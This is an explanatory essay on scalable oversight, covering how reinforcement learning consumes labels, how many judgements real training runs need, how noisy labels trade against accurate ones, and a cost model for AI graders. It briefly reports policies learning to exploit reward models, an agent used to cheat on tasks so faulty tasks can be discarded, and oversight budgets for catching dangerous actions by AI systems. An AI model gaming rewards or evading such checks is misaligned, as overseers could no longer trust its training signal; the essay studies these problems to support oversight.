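# Training AI models to help humans supervise AI, and why this may use human effort better than direct labelling

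## Training from judgements, and two reasons human supervision runs short

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant largely by training it on judgements of whether its outputs are good or bad. People are the obvious source, but they are slow and expensive, and sometimes they cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Researchers have therefore begun to train models that help with the judging. Some score outputs in people's place, while others point out mistakes to a human reader or pick the cases a person should see. This work is usually called "scalable oversight", and it covers two different problems.

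### How a model learns from judgements

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to judge the predictions, because the text contains the answer. A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it continues a text when the user wanted a reply. For example, the pretrained version of GPT-4 did not readily follow instructions (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*).

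Next, people write demonstrations of the answers they would like to see, and the model learns to imitate them. Google DeepMind's plan for safe advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists two drawbacks: good demonstrations are fairly expensive to write, and a single demonstration doesn't show how one response compares with another. Rating an answer is generally quicker than writing one.

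Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes use of this. Suppose the prompt is "Explain in two sentences why the Moon changes shape over a month." The model answers four times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and each answer receives a reward, a number that stands for its quality. The model in training is the *policy*, and each complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*. The figures here are invented.

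| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and clear: we see more or less of the sunlit half | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | Wrong: blames the Earth's shadow | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| C | Correct, with some unexplained astronomy terms | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| D | Correct, but runs to five sentences | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The average reward is 0.5. The algorithm now changes the parameters so that answers like A become more probable, answers like B less so, and C and D shift a little in either direction. In its simplest form the update is

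$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ rollouts, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average. The term after the bracket is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to make that rollout more probable, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The steps are small. After this one the policy would still blame the Earth's shadow nearly as often as before, so training repeats the cycle over many prompts.

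Each of the four rollouts is a *learning event*, which is an output of the policy that receives a judgement used in an update. The judgement is called the *label*, and it can be a score (as here), a choice between two outputs, or a verdict of right or wrong. Labels carry little information. The update contains only the number 0.1, with no explanation of B's mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, however long somebody thought about it.

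### Who gives the label

In *direct human labelling*, a person judges every output used in training, without any help from AI. It is the natural baseline for comparing other methods, though developers often don't use it. When a program can check the result, for example by running code against its tests or comparing a sum with the known total, the program supplies the reward and no person needs to judge the output. For tasks like the Moon question, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a sample of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores the policy's rollouts. The reward model therefore does much of the labelling, even though the name RLHF suggests direct human labelling.

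In *model-assisted supervision*, a person gives the label with a model's help, such as a list of suspected errors. In *model-based supervision*, a model gives the label, and people shape that model or check its work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used one fact-checking model in both roles. As an assistant, the model gave human raters material such as search results and quoted evidence, and the raters judged whether a sentence was accurate. As a rater, the model made that judgement itself.

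A human rater assisted by a model still needs some minutes for every label, though perhaps fewer than before. If the model gives the labels itself, each additional label takes no human time, so people spend their hours building the grader and finding out where it fails. An assisted rater can reject a bad hint, although people who receive a persuasive explanation along with the answer may simply defer to it. When a model is the grader, its mistakes go straight into the training update unless somebody catches them.

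### Too hard to judge, or too many to judge

Human supervision can run short because the output is too difficult for a person to judge. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. A rater can still give it a label, but the label will be unreliable, and a policy trained on such labels will learn to produce whatever looks right.

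Supervision can also run short when people are able to judge every output. Anyone with a basic knowledge of astronomy can grade four of the Moon answers in a couple of minutes. But a long training run can produce more rollouts than the available people have time to grade, even if the labels they do give are good.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether more time would help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws roughly this line. It classes errors caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, and treats as fundamental the problem that people can judge badly even with perfect information and extended time. The line is blurry in practice, because harder outputs take longer to check, and people run short of hours well before they become unable to judge. Google DeepMind's plan describes a legal contract of several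 thousand pages, which expert lawyers could check, but only over a very long time. Even if checking an output takes just three hours, a forty-hour week yields 13 labels, compared with 1,200 at two minutes each.

Both shortages are called "scalable oversight", and the confusion goes back to the early papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers care about how satisfied the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. The user could do that, but not for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Those signals can mislead, since a mess under the rug isn't visible.

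They proposed combining a few careful evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute for them. In their version of the learning problem, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance counts on all of them. They suggested testing this on simple control tasks, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts. The aim was for the agent to learn almost as fast as if it saw its reward on every attempt. The robot in the example doesn't have to be cleverer than its user.

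Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a system that may be better than people at most of what a task requires, which is a shortage of human ability. The paper cites Amodei and colleagues for the term, as nearly everyone does, even though their cleaning robot illustrates a shortage of human time. More recent papers often treat the two shortages as one problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits both earlier papers with the goal of letting weaker but trustworthy overseers supervise stronger systems, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of AI behaviour as sources of the problem.

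The older meaning is now so uncommon that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both definitions, reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That claim seems too strong if reward models count, since they are meant to extend a limited number of human judgements to many outputs. It is fairer if it refers only to people reading and understanding what AI systems produce.

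To avoid the ambiguity, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) used the term "amplified oversight" in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They meant supervision of any single situation that comes as close as possible to the verdict of a human who fully understood why the AI system produced its output. They explained that others often call this scalable oversight, but that it need not include scaling to large numbers of situations. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan also separates the two. It covers amplified oversight first, then the problem that remains even if amplified oversight works, which is that good judgement will still be too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful model. For this, Google DeepMind proposes delegating to cheaper AI judges, but warns that they will be less accurate than the expensive oversight and typically weaker than the policy they judge.

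The argument that models can help people provide more good supervision per hour of work mainly concerns the shortage of time. It applies to outputs that a person could assess correctly, though nobody has the hours to assess them all. Researchers can therefore test a quicker way of judging these outputs by having people carefully assess a sample and measuring how often the two judgements agree. They cannot run this test on outputs that no person can assess correctly, because they have nothing to compare against.

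### Testing supervision where the answer is known

Sandwiching is a way around that second difficulty. Bowman and colleagues developed it from an earlier proposal that nobody had tested. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to perform the task reliably. They may use any technique they like, but they can't get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. At the end, the experts assess how well the non-experts did.

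The paper uses medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The exercise would test whether people without medical training can get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay consistent. Clinicians would then grade the outcome. If the method failed, the researchers would revise it and repeat the exercise until they had a method that non-experts could apply correctly the first time, without an expert to correct them.

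Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

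Only five people took part in each task, and the researchers left one of them out of each analysis because that person did too well unaided for the sandwiching design (84% on MMLU, against 57% for the others). The QuALITY questions are meant for any college-educated reader of English, and the researchers made them hard by allowing five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Half of an experiment designed to study systems that outperform people therefore tested people who were short of time, which makes it better evidence for the efficiency argument than its framing suggests.

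To say how much a method helped, researchers often report the *performance gap recovered*, a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}$$

If raters alone are right 60% of the time, experts 90%, and raters with an assistant 75%, the assistant has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means the method reached the ceiling. The value is negative if the help makes raters less accurate.

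Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and trained a much stronger model on its labels, mistakes included. The baseline was the small model's accuracy, and the ceiling was the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between baseline and ceiling on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions. Recovery was much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like a reward model's.

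The ratio is unreliable when the baseline and ceiling are close. If they are 60% and 62%, a single percentage point of luck moves it by 0.5. A high value in one set-up may also not carry over to others. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached 0.23 on a pair of small open models after a week of tuning existing methods, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same pair. The best new method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems but 0.47 on code, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's production training system.

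The formula doesn't include human effort. A scheme that recovers 0.8 of the gap with ten hours of rating gets the same score as one that needs a thousand hours, so any claim about efficiency also has to report the hours.

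## How many judgements a training run needs

The hours of human work depend on how many labels training needs, and reinforcement learning needs a great many. Each label provides very little information for updating the policy, and old labels lose most of their value for training once the policy has changed.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Suppose a policy writes out a long solution to a mathematics problem and receives a verdict of right or wrong. Information theory measures what it can learn from that verdict in bits, one bit being the information in the toss of a fair coin. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

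$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity, the entropy, measures how uncertain the verdict was before it arrived. Its slope is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive below $p=0.5$ and negative above it, so the maximum falls at a 50% success rate and equals exactly one bit. At a success rate of 10% or 90% a verdict carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. The solution may run to thousands of words, but the policy wrote those words itself, and without the verdict it can't tell whether to write more like them.

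Many training algorithms compare each rollout's reward with the average for the same question, as in the Moon example. If all sixteen attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the question has no effect on the update. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they dropped such groups and stopped using questions that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time. A computer can identify these groups with little effort, but human raters would have to mark all sixteen attempts before finding out that a group was useless.

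People also make mistakes, so an even split between two answers can be a misleading sign of how much the labels tell us. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes raters who hardly pay attention. Their choices are almost random, so the entropy is near its maximum, but the labels contain almost no information about which answer is better. Less extreme carelessness also makes labels less informative. If a rater gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a label carries at most $1-H(0.2)=0.28$ bits about the right one, and it takes between three and four such labels to match one perfect label.

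In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these numbers with pretraining. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model predicts in one step. Picking one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides the roughly $3\times10^{13}$ bits that GPT-4's parameters could hold by the roughly $10^{13}$ tokens in its training data, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

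Reasoning models in 2025 typically wrote more than 10,000 tokens before they received a verdict, so they got less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens per attempt. On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. A grader can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He adds that a lot of what pretraining teaches is of little value, such as the exact wording of a forum comment.

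The ratio per token measures how much computing each bit requires. It doesn't determine the number of labels, because a rater gives one label per rollout whether the rollout has 10,000 tokens or a million, though the longer one takes longer to read. The important limit for human labelling is that each pass/fail label provides at most one bit. If it takes 10,000 bits to specify the change a developer wants in the policy, training needs at least 10,000 labels, and more when the success rate is far from 50% or the raters are careless.

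### How few bits might be enough

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well, probably because its few bits come from verdicts on exactly the behaviour the developer wants, such as solving equations. Pretraining trains a model to predict every token, including incidental ones, so the model gets better at solving equations only as a by-product. If the pretrained model already solves such problems occasionally, a small adjustment may be enough to make it solve them regularly.

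The speed of the early gains fits this explanation. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a model's average accuracy on 512 held-out problems rose from 42.8% before reinforcement learning to 65.7% after 20 updates and 75.3% after 100. The first fifth of the updates produced about 70% of the improvement. Before this training, the model already solved 88% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, so it mostly had to become more reliable.

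In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how few parameters training needs to change to improve a model's reasoning. They froze a model of about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 added ones, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model makes many attempts at a problem, the features that matter for success correlate with reward, while the irrelevant ones average out. Imitation training has no reward to distinguish the features of a worked solution that matter from those that don't.

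Part of the gain may have been easy to achieve. Another table in the paper, with baselines from a different team, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on the same problems, so the 76% may partly reflect how the model was prompted or scored. Morris and colleagues also say this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Their run used far more verdicts than the theoretical minimum. The 13 numbers hold 208 bits, but the run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 verdicts, or more than 400 for every bit the training could store. "Tens of steps" can also mislead, because each step contains many rollouts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a small model's accuracy during training rose from 7% to 41% by step 50. Each step used 128 questions with 8 attempts at each, so the algorithm had received 51,200 verdicts by then.

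Supporters of the argument from well-aimed bits accept that it applies only to changes close to what the pretrained model can already do. A model that never solves a problem gets a reward of zero on every attempt and learns nothing from it, and nobody could teach a model English from scratch with rewards alone. Developers deal with this by first training the model on text that resembles the target task, until it succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

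Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes a policy much better at the tasks a developer picks but little better at others, and the opposing argument from well-aimed bits also implies that a policy improves mainly on the rewarded tasks. If that is right, a developer who wants a policy to be good at fifty kinds of work needs labels for all fifty. But some skills carry over. Reflection, an American AI company, reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model's score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training that contained no browsing tasks.

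### Do models need more examples than people?

People also disagree about whether AI models will always need so much data. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that models learn far less from each example than people do. Somebody who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour has encountered about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The gap persists after pretraining, which matters more for labelling. A model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading criteria, far more teachers than an educated person needs to learn a new programming language.

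Patel answers the usual objections. The human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters, which limits any head start evolution may have given people. People born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, even though they miss the great deal of data that sight or hearing provides. Larger models get more from the same data, but only up to a point. In the standard formula for how performance grows, model size and data contribute separately, and even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

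A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong takes the opposite view, arguing that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects and people move, which a network starting from nothing also has to learn. The essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the familiar cues in a simple platform game, for instance by drawing recognisable objects as plain blocks. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two for the original.

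The essay also argues that developers have left good methods unused. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, beat the human baseline on the typical Atari game after about two hours of play. Language models have no equivalent, partly because fresh text and automatic checks have been easy enough to get that developers haven't needed to use them sparingly.

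Steven Byrnes, whose views the essay discusses, objected in the comments that machines still compare badly with brains when both have had the same experience. Nobody knows a general learning algorithm that could train for eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. Byrnes also thinks that games a program plays "in its head" should count towards its practice. That seems right for comparing brains with machines, but imagined attempts need not take up a rater's time, because a learned model can judge them without new labels.

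The essay is convincing about driving and video games, but less so about Patel's programming language, because the models in that example have already been pretrained. Present methods use many labels. If Patel is right, every new skill will continue to need many however big the models get, but if the essay is right, the number should fall as models start with more knowledge and developers adopt methods that use fewer labels.

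### Why old labels go stale

One set of labelled pictures can train any number of image classifiers, because the correct labels don't depend on the classifier. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital, why feedback on a model's own outputs is different. If people score a question-answering system's answers, the scores apply only to those answers. As the system learns, it gives other answers, which need new scores. A developer who trains a second system has to start collecting scores again.

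The answer that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon is wrong throughout training, so its old label stays correct. But once the policy has stopped giving that answer, the label no longer helps to choose between the policy's current answers.

There is a mathematical side to this as well. The update in the Moon example assumes that the current policy wrote the rollouts. To use a rollout $y$ from an older version, the algorithm has to multiply its contribution by

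$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

which corrects for how much more or less probable the rollout has become. For long outputs this weight behaves badly. If training has made each token of a 10,000-token rollout just 0.1% more probable, the rollout as a whole has become $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000, times as probable, and it would drown out everything else in the update. Developers can cap the weights, but the correction is then no longer exact.

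In practice, training runs use recent rollouts. Khatri and colleagues tested several limits on how many updates the policy could run ahead of the rollouts, and got the best results with a limit of eight. The training described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) discards any rollout more than four updates old, and the five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) set limits of two to eight model versions. Questions can be reused for longer. The method in *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses questions that the policy gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, up to fifteen times each, but the policy writes new answers every time, and each answer needs a new verdict.

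Because rollouts expire, direct human labelling would be hard to organise even with plenty of money. With 512 rollouts per update and a limit of eight updates, raters would have to return about 4,096 labels before the oldest rollouts expired. At 25 labels an hour, 164 people could do this in an hour, but they would have to keep repeating it until training ended. Christiano proposed training what is now called a reward model alongside the policy, to score new answers as they appeared.

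### Counting the judgements in real runs

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the number of rollouts in a run as

$$C=B_p\times n\times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of questions in each update, $n$ the number of attempts at each question and $M$ the number of updates. They also found that the best value of $n$ rises with the computing budget before it levels off. In one series of experiments, going as high as 2,048 attempts per question brought no improvement over 512. Up to that point, a developer with more computing power will want more verdicts on the same question.

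The Chinese company DeepSeek published all three numbers for its model R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts, and training ran for 10,400 updates, for a total of 5.32 million rollouts.

If people had labelled all of R1-Zero's rollouts directly at 25 an hour, the pace in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, even a round 10,000 updates would have required 5.12 million labels and about 205,000 hours of work. That is about 100 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The assumed pace is probably too fast, because rollouts could reach 65,536 tokens late in training, roughly the length of a short novel, and nobody could read that much in two and a half minutes. A rater who looked only at the final answer could go faster.

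More recent runs are much bigger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks for its model Beam. Labelling them at the same pace would take 4 million hours, or four weeks of full-time work by 25,000 raters. The table applies this calculation to the runs mentioned so far.

| Training run | Rollouts | Hours at 25 an hour | Person-years |
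|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, first 50 updates | 51,200 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 13 trained numbers | 90,000 | 3,600 | 2 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 460 updates | 471,000 | 18,800 | 9 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 5.32 million | 213,000 | 106 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | over 100 million | over 4 million | over 2,000 |

A small team could make enough judgements for the smallest entry, so direct labelling is possible for a short run that improves one skill. But developers usually train more than once. Morris and colleagues, for example, tried several learning rates for each size of update and repeated the runs with three random seeds. Every run produces new rollouts that need to be judged.

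### Where a program can give the verdict

None of the runs in the table relied on people to judge each rollout. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek computed rewards by rule, using answer keys for mathematics and test cases for code, and added a reward for outputs in the required format. It did not use learned reward models in this training because it had seen policies learn to exploit them.

Such a verifiable reward also avoids Christiano's problem. Once someone has worked out the right answer to a question, a program can check any number of attempts by any version of any policy. The label is attached to the question, as the cat's was to its photograph. R1-Zero's 5.32 million rollouts came from 1.6 passes through the data, which works out at about 208,000 questions.

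Human effort then goes into the questions and the checks, which can also take a lot of work. For Beam, Reflection collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million. On tasks at a computer's command line, a reference solution had to earn full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero every time. An AI agent then tried to get full marks by cheating, and Reflection threw out every task where it succeeded. Other models checked the tasks for less obvious faults, and human experts checked how well those models did this. Each task had roughly a hundred rollouts, so a company has good reason to spend people's time on the tasks rather than on judging each rollout.

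Programs can now check more kinds of work than they could at the time of R1-Zero. As of 2025, DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long. A year later, this kind of reinforcement learning was a major part of Beam's training. Mathematical proofs are harder to check by rule when written in ordinary language, because there is no single answer to compare. The training in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* used part of its computing power to run models as judges.

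Many everyday uses have no such check. DeepSeek considers it difficult to build a dependable reward for writing, for example. The same is true of open-ended advice, the tone of a reply, and whether an answer is helpful without being harmful. Developers can use human feedback for these. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for instance, most of the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, and a separate round of RLHF at the end improved how the model followed instructions and dealt with users.

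The last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's finished model, R1, had 1,700 updates. Learned reward models scored general requests only in the final 400, because longer training against them risked teaching the policy to exploit their mistakes. At 512 rollouts per update, those 400 updates produced about 205,000 rollouts. Some were reasoning problems that rules could score, but labelling all of them by hand would have taken one person four years.

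## What an hour of human judgement buys: the efficiency argument

Nobody is going to hire 25,000 raters for one training run. When no program can check the outputs, a developer with limited human hours can train on the few labels that those hours produce, or use the hours to build something that labels the rest. The case for the second option goes like this:

1. Training needs labels on $N$ outputs, and $N$ is large.
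2. In the hours available, people can label far fewer than $N$ outputs at adequate quality.
3. A model can learn to judge outputs from far fewer than $N$ human judgements, or can follow written instructions for judging them.
4. The model's labels are cheap.
5. The model's mistakes either average out over many labels or are mistakes that people can find and correct in the hours they have left.

People produce more good supervision per hour by shaping, helping and checking a supervising model than by labelling outputs themselves.

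All five premises are empirical, so the argument may hold for some tasks and not others. Only "adequate quality" involves a choice, because the developer has to decide how many wrong labels to accept. The counts in the previous section support premises 1 and 2 for large runs, and anyone can check premise 4 against a price list. Premises 3 and 5 are more doubtful. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it, because a million cheap labels that share one mistake will train the policy to make that mistake.

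### Oversight on a budget

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the lack of human time more central to scalable oversight than the lack of human ability. Better techniques would let people reach the same quality of judgement with less work.

A developer can spend only a tiny part of a project's budget on human work for each action. Fifty raters working for a year have about 100,000 hours, which is 68 seconds for each of R1-Zero's 5.32 million rollouts. At that rate, an output that takes an hour to check is effectively uncheckable, although any of the fifty raters could check it. Shlegeris accepts that the difference between impractical and impossible to check disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would take more than the project's whole budget. But he expects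 much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. If such a system did something dangerous, the developer could probably detect it by spending the entire budget on that one action, but could easily miss it with the amount available per action.

A reader asked in the comments what it would mean to understand a single action, such as a left turn in a maze. A reply gave the example of an AI system that fixes a bug in a large program. The reviewer has to understand enough of the code and the tests to judge how good the fix is and whether it does harm, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

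Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. Throughput is how many labels of a given quality a fixed budget produces, and latency is how long each label takes to arrive. Hiring more raters raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency. If an expert needs three hours to judge an output, a thousand experts will still deliver their first labels after three hours. This delay makes the labels less useful for training, because the policy has changed by the time they arrive. It also holds up an agent that needs approval for a risky action. A model grader can improve both throughput and latency, because it answers quickly and the developer can run many copies. An assistant for human raters reduces latency only if it makes each judgement faster.

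### How many poor labels equal a good one

Quick labels tend to be less accurate, so a comparison of costs needs an exchange rate between the number of labels and their accuracy.

Suppose that plainly written answers are slightly better on average than answers full of jargon. A perfect judge who compared many pairs would choose the plain answer a little more than half the time. Count each choice of the plain answer as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, and call the average of these perfect labels $\mu$, a small number. Now take a rater who is right with probability $p$ and makes mistakes at random. Each mistake turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse, so this rater's labels average

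$$p\mu-(1-p)\mu=(2p-1)\mu.$$

A single label still varies by about 1 around its average, and the average of $n$ labels varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The signal is therefore $\mu\,(2p-1)\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the noise. With perfect labels it would be $\mu\sqrt{n}$ times as large, so $n$ labels of accuracy $p$ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n(2p-1)^2$$

perfect ones.

| Accuracy | Value of one label | Labels needed to match a perfect one |
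|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 87.7% | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 75.1% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A label at 87.7% accuracy is worth about 2.3 labels at 75.1%. An assistant that raised a rater's accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7% would therefore be worth using if each judgement took less than 2.3 times as long.

The formula requires that mistakes be independent and equally likely in both directions, and that each label carry only a weak signal. The previous section's estimate, that three to four labels at 80% accuracy match a perfect one, was for judging a single output. For detecting a slight tendency across many outputs, which is closer to what a training update picks up, the formula gives 2.8 labels.

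The same factor appears in older work on crowdsourced labelling. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proved that the number of workers needed per item is proportional to $1/q$, where $q$ measures the crowd's collective reliability. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines collective reliability as the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the workers. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) found that random flips multiply the estimation error by about $1/(2p-1)$ for a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes about $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many labels.

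Noisy labels can also be good value in evaluation. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to buy one noisy label for each of many items, rather than to buy several labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote.

For reinforcement learning, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random mistakes change the course of training. A false positive is a reward for a bad output, and a false negative is a refusal to reward a good one. In their model of training, the policy improves at a speed proportional to

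$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate},$$

which equals $2p-1$ when the two rates are the same. As long as $J$ is above zero, the policy eventually gets as good as it would with perfect labels. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same threshold. The speed depends on $2p-1$ without the square because the model tracks the average update and leaves out the noise around it. At 75% accuracy, then, a run needs somewhere between two and four times as many labels, depending on how much the noise matters.

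Some models have improved despite far worse labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. By the formula, each noisy label was worth a twenty-fifth of a perfect one. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, and a related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same test from completely random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and some suspect that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. Qwen's tolerance of bad labels may therefore be weak evidence of how much the labels are worth.

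*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a similar problem, because better labels could improve the result only a little. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.869 with 30% of each. Even with labels that were wrong half the time in both directions, and so contained no information, the score peaked at 0.781. All of these runs also used the same random seed.

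### A cost model

Let $w$ be the cost of an hour of human work, $H$ the number of hours, $c$ the computing cost of one model label and $n$ the number of labels. Model-based supervision then costs

$$B=wH+cn$$

and produces the equivalent of $n\,(2p_m(H)-1)^2$ perfect labels. The grader's accuracy $p_m$ depends on $H$, because people use those hours to write its instructions, label examples for it and look for its mistakes. In direct labelling, each label takes $t$ hours and has accuracy $p_h$, so $H$ hours produce the equivalent of $\frac{H}{t}(2p_h-1)^2$ perfect labels.

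Every hour of direct labelling therefore has the same return. Hours spent on a grader produce no training labels at first, but afterwards each label costs only $c$. The next table uses invented figures. Raters cost $30 an hour, give 25 labels an hour and are right 90% of the time. The grader takes 200 hours of human work, after which it is right 80% of the time and each label costs one cent.

| | Direct, same hours | Direct, same money | Grader |
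|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 200 | 533 | 200 |
| Total cost | $6,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 13,333 | 1,000,000 |
| Equivalent perfect labels | 3,200 | 8,533 | 360,000 |

For the same money, the grader provides 42 times as much supervision, even though it is wrong twice as often. This advantage depends on the size of the run. If there were only 9,000 rollouts to label, spending the 200 hours on direct labelling would achieve about as much.

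Models can realistically produce a comparison between two answers for about one cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) paid about that much in *Human or Synthetic?*, where one model wrote the whole conversation and another chose the better answer. They estimated the price of a human comparison at $1.30. Nearly all of the cent went on judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote would have cost about 0.03 cents.

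### Mistakes that more labels do not remove

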